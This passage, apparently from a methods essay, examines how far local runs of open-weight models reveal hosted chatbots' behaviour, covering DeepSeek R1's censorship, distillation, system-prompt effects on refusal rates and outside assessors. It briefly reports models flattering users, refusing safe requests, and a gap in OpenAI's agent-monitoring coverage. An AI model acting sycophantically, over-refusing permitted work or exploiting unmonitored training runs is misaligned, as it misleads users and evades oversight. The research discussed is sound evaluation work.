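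The DeepSeek model on the laptop was also a different one, a version of DeepSeek-V2 smaller than a Llama model of just over 40 gigabytes. The official site had presumably moved to V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and would take up more than 300 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. The test therefore changed both the model and where it ran.

Two questions, apparently asked once each, are also far too few. A model that refuses one sensitive question in four would still answer both 56 per cent of the time. Even eight questions can mislead badly. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared how often models censored questions about China and matching questions about Western countries. With eight questions of each kind, DeepSeek's V3-0324 censored the China questions 75 percentage points more often. With 32 of each, it censored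 them 3 points less often. Baidu's ERNIE censored the China questions 50 points less often with eight of each and 74 points more often with 32.

### Why "R1" on a laptop is a different model

The full R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is far too large for a laptop. People who run "R1" at home get a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on R1's output. DeepSeek made six of these by training existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. Most of what the distilled models learned therefore came from their original training by Alibaba or Meta.

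Very little of R1's censorship carried over to the distilled models, at least in English. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) took 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored and put them to all six distilled models, running on the researchers' own graphics cards. Each model censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of them, or roughly 15 to 30 questions. Someone who tried one of these models at home could therefore wrongly conclude that R1 was uncensored.

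Distillation can pass censorship on, however. When Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a set of 1,000 examples to which they had added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan, it gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's own distilled models probably censor so little because its 800,000 samples contained few such answers. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported a similar case from the AI company CTGT. A model that CTGT had distilled from a DeepSeek model said that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. The DeepSeek model had not said this.

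The results differ in Chinese. Frank had people read 32 Chinese answers from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and they classed 78 per cent as propaganda, compared with 94 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the distilled model started out as a Qwen model, its propaganda may come from Alibaba's training and have little to do with R1. Frank labels the distilled model "DeepSeek-R1" in the tables, so a reader could easily mistake the 78 per cent for a finding about the full model.

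### What the 10,030 questions can show

Naseh and colleagues began with 96 sensitive topics taken from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write 1,164 more. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, because R1 might refuse those for ordinary safety reasons. Finally, they asked R1 the remaining questions and kept only the ones it censored.

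They counted two kinds of reply as censorship. In 97.3 per cent of cases R1 gave a stock answer in praise of China or its government's position, such as a paragraph on Taiwan having always been part of China. In the other 2.7 per cent, about 270 questions, it openly refused. Either way, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first.

R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 per cent by construction, which distorts any comparison with another model. For example, two models might each censor half of 1,000 questions, independently of each other. If a researcher keeps only the 500 questions that the first model censored, the first will have a censorship rate of 100 per cent and the second about 50 per cent, although both censored the same share of the full set.

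The same problem affects the paper's comparison with DeepSeek-V3. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure, where it gave stock answers to 12.92 per cent of the questions and refused 0.48 per cent. The question set already excluded any question that R1 answered but V3 would have censored, so the gap between R1's 100 per cent and V3's 13.4 per cent is too wide, though these figures don't show by how much.

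Even allowing for the selection, R1 still censored a great deal. About 1,030 of the 1,164 questions written by GPT-4o were in the final set, so R1 censored at least 88 per cent of them. Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 2,880 new questions, 30 for each topic, and did not filter these by R1's response. R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions on 86 of the 96 topics. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, for the Great Leap Forward. When they translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

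### Did R1 itself censor them?

Naseh and colleagues write that R1's censorship persists when people run the model privately, but they don't say where they ran the full R1. They ran the distilled models on one to four A100 chips. Four A100s have at most 320 gigabytes of memory, but the full R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at eight bits per weight, so they must have run it on something else. If they used DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek's filters could have produced some of the results.

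Several details of the replies still suggest that the censorship comes from the model's weights. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise and translate 1,965 of the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. A keyword filter should have caught many of these texts, but a model that has learned to answer certain questions in a certain way could well summarise and translate them.

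R1 refused a question about Tiananmen Square with two sentences: an apology and a statement that it is an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. A distilled model running on the researchers' own chips gave exactly the same two sentences in reply to a different question about the square. No filter at DeepSeek could have inserted them there, so they must have come from the distilled model's weights, most likely because it was trained on R1 output that contained them.

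R1's visible reasoning sometimes refers to the restrictions too. In January 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a passage that included a reminder to leave out controversies about Xinjiang "to stay compliant". A filter that deletes text could not have written this, but a hidden system prompt could have encouraged it, and the quotation comes without a record of where R1 was running.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's official API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. Four requests produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning dealt with the topic, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The error messages clearly came from the service. The 72 evasive answers could have come from the weights or from something DeepSeek's API added,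 and the study cannot show which.

R1dacted found far more censorship than Qiu and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues suggested that R1dacted had tested distilled models with stricter moderation, but the distilled models in that paper censored far less than R1. The choice of prompts explains part of the difference, and so does the definition of censorship. R1dacted counted an on-topic answer as censored if it only repeated the party line, while Qiu and colleagues looked for missing keywords.

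The form of the request may also matter. Qiu and colleagues asked R1 to comment on a "social issue", and it wrote some relevant reasoning whenever its response wasn't blocked or blank. R1dacted used direct questions, and R1 skipped the reasoning on all 10,030.

### Watching the filter delete an answer

A filter can also give itself away in the data that a service sends to the user's browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, recorded and decrypted this traffic for five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to each in English and in both Chinese scripts, five times over, with web search available. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked at least once:

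| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek (V3) | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (2.5-Max) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The services blocked messages at different stages. Some blocks came as soon as the user sent the question, before any search or reply, and DeepSeek's server gave "content filter" as the reason for stopping. Others came after a web search, when the server had sent the list of results but no answer.

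The clearest evidence comes from blocks at the output stage. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up showing only a content warning. The model had written the answer, so its weights cannot be the reason it disappeared. Comparing what the server sends with what the page shows requires no local copy, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. In blocked replies from DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the browser was on average nearly as long as a normal answer. About 62 per cent of DeepSeek's 230 blocks happened at the output stage.

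DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage on all five attempts. Blocking at the output stage was much less consistent. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at this stage, only 29 had it blocked every time, because the model words its reply differently on each attempt and the filter reacts to the words. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different results from the same weights and the same filter.

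Search may also affect whether DeepSeek answers. Excluding questions blocked at the input stage, DeepSeek answered 88 per cent of the time when it skipped the search and 22 per cent when it completed one. But DeepSeek's software decided when to search, and it may have searched more often for the sensitive questions.

Ablove and colleagues also found refusals that came with no sign of a filter. On 36 occasions, DeepSeek's server sent a complete, normal reply made up of the same two sentences that R1 and the distilled model had given Naseh and colleagues. The official service therefore had both a model that sometimes refused and a filter that deleted answers when the model did not refuse. Users could hardly tell the two apart without inspecting the network traffic, because a block at DeepSeek's input stage looked just like a refusal on the page.

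### Which layer does what

| What the user sees | Most likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An error, or a refusal before any answer has begun | Input filter, if the traffic contains a filter message | The server stops before the model replies |
| An answer that appears and then vanishes | Output filter | The server sends the answer, then a filter message |
| A complete answer that repeats the party line | Weights | R1 does this in several languages, but not when it summarises or translates |
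| A complete refusal in DeepSeek's standard wording | Weights | A distilled model gave the same refusal on the researchers' own chips |

The last two rows are less certain than the first two because none of these studies documents a local run of the full R1. A researcher with enough hardware could remove most of the doubt by running the 2,880 new questions on the downloaded weights with no system prompt.

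*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws much the same distinction for R1, with the official app adding filters to a model that already refuses questions or gives party-line answers. It describes the censorship as more than a thin layer over a neutral model, but not as a fixed part of the model's nature. The blogger was therefore half right, since the official service does add censorship, but the model also censors plenty without it.

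The share of refusals that comes from the model rather than the service differs between models. Naseh and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals among the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, although they give no figure. Most of QwQ's refusals therefore seem to come from the service. Conclusions about R1 may not apply to other Chinese models, and conclusions about those models may not apply to R1.

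### Later Chinese models

Refusals have become a poorer measure of what the weights do. Frank asked several generations of downloadable Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
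| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Counting only refusals would have made Qwen3.5 look the most open of the three, although its answers followed the party line most closely. The numbers are small, and the judge rated two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as close to refusals, so the drop from four refusals to zero may be exaggerated. The high scores are harder to dismiss, because the same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western countries.

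Answers from the same weights can also vary. Qwen3 usually makes false statements about the Uyghurs but occasionally answers truthfully, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). One truthful answer on a laptop therefore does not prove that the weights are uncensored.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has measured how often models repeat misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. In September 2025, its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as American models did. For DeepSeek-V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.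 Because the weights can run locally, TechRepublic attributes the pattern to them.

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a larger gap between languages. It agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The Chinese figure was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The Kimi chatbot that Ablove and colleagues had tested eight months earlier blocked almost as many questions in English as in Chinese. That was an older model and a different measure, but it would make sense for a filter to block a topic in every language and for training to mainly affect answers in the language used for most of the training.

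Several recent studies could not separate the model's own behaviour from the provider's changes. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status using only cloud APIs. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error to some of the sensitive questions. Ablove and colleagues had seen Qwen's input filter return the same code, so a filter probably caused the errors. The answers that did come back could reflect the weights, the service or both.

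*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country. The Chinese models refused more often when the activity concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, especially if the activity could bring people together for collective action. The experiments could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the service, but the gap also appeared among the open-weight models, so a provider's filter is less likely to explain all of it.

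Researchers who have the weights can also examine a model's internal features, which an app's filter could not have created. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in models it labels Deepseek-R1 and Qwen3, and measured its effect on their answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and press freedom.

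## What a local run cannot show

DeepSeek is easier to study this way because the company publishes the weights behind its own app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can only run a different model as a substitute. The usefulness of that substitute depends on how similarly open and closed models behave, which few studies have measured directly.

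### From a company's open model to its closed one

Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not those of Gemini, so only Gemma can be run locally. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, then rejected every answer for up to eight turns. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration and despair. Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70 per cent of the eight-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced long passages of self-criticism, while models from the other five families reached 5 less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested only Gemma would have been right to suspect a similar problem in Gemini, but wrong to expect an identical one, because Gemini's replies did not break down into incoherent capitals as Gemma's sometimes did.

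Soligo and colleagues also looked for the source of Gemma's expressions of frustration by comparing it with its base model, the version before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. The later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers could not repeat this comparison for Gemini because they had no access to its base model. The same stage of training may be responsible in Gemini too, but that is an inference by analogy with Gemma.

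OpenAI's models are less alike. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving honestly or safely has some drawback, such as standing by a criticism when the user claims to be an expert. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b passed 66.9 per cent. Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4o passed 64.0 per cent, GPT-5 Mini 79.2 and GPT-5.2 87.1. A researcher who used gpt-oss as a stand-in for GPT-5.2 would have expected about two and a half times as many failures as there were. GPT-4o's pass rate is closer to that of gpt-oss, but models with similar pass rates can fail different scenarios. The study also tested the closed models through APIs, so even a perfect match would not have shown how ChatGPT behaves.

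Models from one company resemble each other more than chance would predict. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared 32 models' answers to 10,000 prompts and found that 21 of the models were closest to another from the same family. Random matching would give about five, given the sizes of the families. Bruckner could place a model in its documented family from its one-word answers 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. But models in the same family can still behave very differently. The two outliers in Qiao and colleagues' study, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-72B, were both open-weight models, and both were far from even the newer members of their own families.

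The direction of an effect seems to carry over between models better than its size. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to graduate economics problems and found that 37 of 38 models, open and closed, became less accurate. The average loss was about 12 percentage points, but the worst-affected model lost 27. Someone who tested one open model locally could have correctly predicted that others would also lose accuracy, but not how much.

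The size of an effect is also hard to attribute in safety tests. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found that five open-weight models were much more willing to help with some kinds of harmful request than others. Five closed models showed the same pattern but were less willing to help. Bugaud reached the closed models through GitHub Copilot's command-line program, so the difference could come from either the models or Copilot's product layers. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median safety violation rate of 72.8 per cent for 46 open-weight models and 23.7 per cent for 26 closed ones.

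Sometimes a local model even shows an effect in the opposite direction from the model it stands in for. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared users who asked a model's opinion with users who argued for their own. GPT-5.4 was sycophantic on 55.3 per cent of topics when users asked and 76.3 per cent when they argued. For the open-weight Kimi K2, the rate fell from 31.6 to 23.7 per cent. The study covered only 38 topics, so Kimi K2's fall amounts to three topics and could be chance. Still, a researcher who used Kimi K2 as a stand-in would have missed the eight-topic rise in GPT-5.4.

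Repeating a small part of the study on the closed model reduces this risk. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) did this after finding that open-weight models' political answers changed when they played different characters. GPT-5.1's answers changed in similar directions when it played 100 of those characters. The paper still warns against extending its main claims to commercial systems in general, since this was one model from one company. This kind of check can show that the closed model behaves similarly, but not that it does so for the same reason.

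### No prompt is neutral

Even with the right weights, the researcher has to decide whether to use a system prompt and, if so, which one. Claude's apps always use one, but developers' defaults for open-weight models differ. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5's template supplies a system prompt, while the developers of R1 and Qwen3 recommend an empty one. A run without a system prompt therefore follows the developer's advice for some models and departs from the default for others.

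*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by asking for missing information or leaving important choices to the user. A later check with nine models from 2026 used 600 of its tests under four conditions. One had no system prompt, and the others had short prompts that told the model to be helpful, to support the user's autonomy, or to follow requests directly without unnecessary questions. Five of the models scored as follows:

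| Model | No system prompt | "Helpful" | "Autonomy" | "Direct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 47.7% | 56.7% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9% | 30.9% | 41.3% | 25.1% |

Gemini scored slightly higher than GLM without a system prompt but four points lower with the "direct" prompt, so which of the two does better depends on the prompt and should be reported with it. The two Claude models led all the others by more than 20 points in every condition, so it is fairly safe to say that they do better on this test.

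Some behaviours also depend on the prompt far more than others. Across the nine models, the "autonomy" and "direct" prompts produced scores 30 points apart on leaving important decisions to the user, but only 3 points apart on correcting misinformation. Part of the larger gap comes from models following an instruction, because the "autonomy" prompt tells the model not to take control of important decisions.

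Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a way to separate what a prompt changes from what it mostly leaves alone. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

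*d*′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high *d*′ means the model's refusals distinguish well between unsafe and safe requests. A low *c* means it refuses readily, whether the request is safe or unsafe.

The models differed greatly in *d*′, but the prompts changed it only a little. The prompts had a larger and more consistent effect on *c*, which fell in all 13 models, from an average of 0.553 with prompts that encouraged answering to 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusal. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the average, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 4 to 7 per cent. The model would look safer without being any better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

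A researcher who runs a model locally can therefore report *d*′ with some confidence that it will hold under other prompts, but should report a refusal rate only with the prompt that produced it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a small AI model labelled the replies, and a person who checked 105 of the final labels agreed with 72.

A practical approach is to test several prompts, including an empty one, and report their wording and the range of results. *Dating the Model* (2026) does this with six wordings for multiple-choice questions. But the prompts in such studies are usually a sentence or two long, while those in commercial products can be thousands of words long and come with memory and search results. A range of short prompts may therefore not include anything close to the product. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to the conditions in such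 products.

### When the cause of a harm matters

A local run cannot reproduce harm from a chatbot product's memory or router, but that harm is still real for the people who use the product. The product may also use a less prominent model than the one researchers want to study. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.4 mini when traffic was high or they had reached a limit, so it handled a substantial share of real conversations. Even if researchers had been able to run OpenAI's best model locally, they would have learned little about GPT-5.4 mini's replies.

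For some purposes, the cause of a chatbot's error makes little difference. Petrova and Burden mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a fare policy for bereaved passengers. Such a passenger loses the same amount whether the model made up the policy or the airline's software gave it the wrong document. The cause could matter more in a dispute between the airline and the company that supplied the chatbot.

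Repair nearly always requires knowing the cause. Anthropic could undo part of Claude Code's decline by deleting one instruction, because that instruction had caused it. Adding reassuring text to the puzzles only partly relieved Gemma's distress. In tests by Soligo and colleagues, it lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. Their next repair required the ability to change the model's weights. They trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same question, and the share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent.

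Whether to test a local model or a chatbot product depends on the claim. The claim that training on users' thumbs-up ratings makes a model flatter people is about the model's weights, so a product with memory and a hidden prompt is a poor place to test it. Studies of harms, or of how chatbots affect their users, need the systems people actually use, though Michaelov and colleagues want researchers to justify using them.

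### Shared and secret training data

A local run can show that a habit is in a model's weights, but not how it got there. Developers can train a model on replies from another company's chatbot, either deliberately or because such replies are all over the web. Those replies also reflect the chatbot's product layers, so an instruction in one company's system prompt could become a habit in another company's weights. If a local model and another company's hosted chatbot both flatter users in the same way, that is therefore not enough to conclude that the two companies arrived at the behaviour independently, or that it is common to language models in general.

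Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of such cases, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

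*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. For these three models, that is

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one.

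Models can make the same mistakes without sharing training data, because some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone and some have a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question for which the key gives B and all four models chose D. Agreement between an open and a closed model could come from copying, similar data, a common misconception or a mistake in the test, so it is weak evidence that the behaviour arose independently in each.

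Undisclosed training data also limits what a researcher can say about a single open model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes gpt-oss's training data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Nobody outside OpenAI can search that data for the examples that caused a behaviour seen in a local run. Soligo and colleagues had this problem with Gemma. They traced its expressions of distress to the later stage of training but could not tell what in that stage had caused them.

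A few developers publish their data and training code as well as their weights; Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. Soligo and colleagues suggest studying what in OLMo's training reduced expressions of distress, which outsiders could do because its training is open. The answer would be reliable for OLMo, but using it to explain Gemma or Gemini would again mean generalising from one model to another.

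### The memory that large models need

The memory that the weights take up, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, that is

10¹² × 16 / 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes

or 2 terabytes. At 4 bits it is half a terabyte. The last column of this table gives the number of graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that would hold the weights:

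| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Chips at 16 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 and 1 |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 4 and 1 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek's R1) | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 17 and 5 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 25 and 7 |

The conversation also uses memory, and uses more as it gets longer. A mixture-of-experts design saves less memory than one might hope, because the machine still has to store all the weights. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that even an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 8 gigabytes just to load, which corresponds to 8 bits per weight.

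Most researchers therefore run smaller models, which can be good enough to study a behaviour but are often less capable than the hosted ones. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 226 cases in which a programming tool had broken a program while reorganising it. The small gpt-oss-20b judged 80.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while GPT-5.4 judged 93.8 per cent correctly. A researcher who wants to know why a hosted chatbot mishandles a hard task may find that the local model cannot do the task at all.

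Shared facilities can help with open models that are too large to run at home. Michaelov and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which let researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open-weight models for free. Researchers who use these facilities again depend on someone else's serving software, but a public research facility has less reason than a commercial host to conceal its settings. Neither facility helps with models whose weights a company has not released.

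### Other ways to study a closed model

Researchers who cannot get a closed model's weights have four main ways of finding out where its behaviour comes from:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots in the API | Whether two named versions behave differently under the same prompt | What the provider adds to both, and what the chat product runs |
| Published system prompts and change logs | When the provider says it changed something, and sometimes the wording | Unpublished text and unannounced changes |
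| Tests of the live chat product | What users get on a given date | Which part of the product is responsible, unless its network traffic shows it |
| Assessors inside the company | Potentially, the effect of each part | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

A dated snapshot and a change log are more useful together. If the snapshot behaves the same in May as in April while the chat product changes, and the change log records a new system prompt in between, the prompt is a likely cause. The snapshot serves much like the frozen local model described earlier, except that the researcher has to trust the provider to keep it fixed and can use it only until the provider retires it. Michaelov and colleagues propose that providers let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and offer some assurance that they have done so. They knew of no provider that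 did all of this.

Published system prompts are less complete than they look. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts that Anthropic had published for Claude with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Much of the extra text was instructions for using tools, which makes sense because Anthropic publishes the version for chats without web search. By a rough automatic count, safety rules made up about a third of the published prompts and 9 per cent of the leaked ones.

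Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaks are accurate. Four of the five contained at least 76 per cent of the published text's five-word sequences, which suggests they are largely genuine, while the fifth contained only 38 per cent. A researcher who adds the published prompt to an API request probably still omits most of what the model receives in the app. Patsakis and colleagues also found that thousands of words could change between versions of a prompt, so a leak soon goes out of date.

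Outside assessors could in principle avoid most of these problems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what its own employees have (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

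Deep access can reveal things that no analysis of a chatbot's replies would show. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. When the test began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. An assessor with suitable access could also run a chatbot's real weights with and without its real system prompt, a comparison that outsiders can only imitate. Assessors who work on safety may not do this for everyday complaints, because they have more serious risks to examine than replies that have become shorter or more flattering. Other researchers would have to take the result on trust, because they could not repeat the test.
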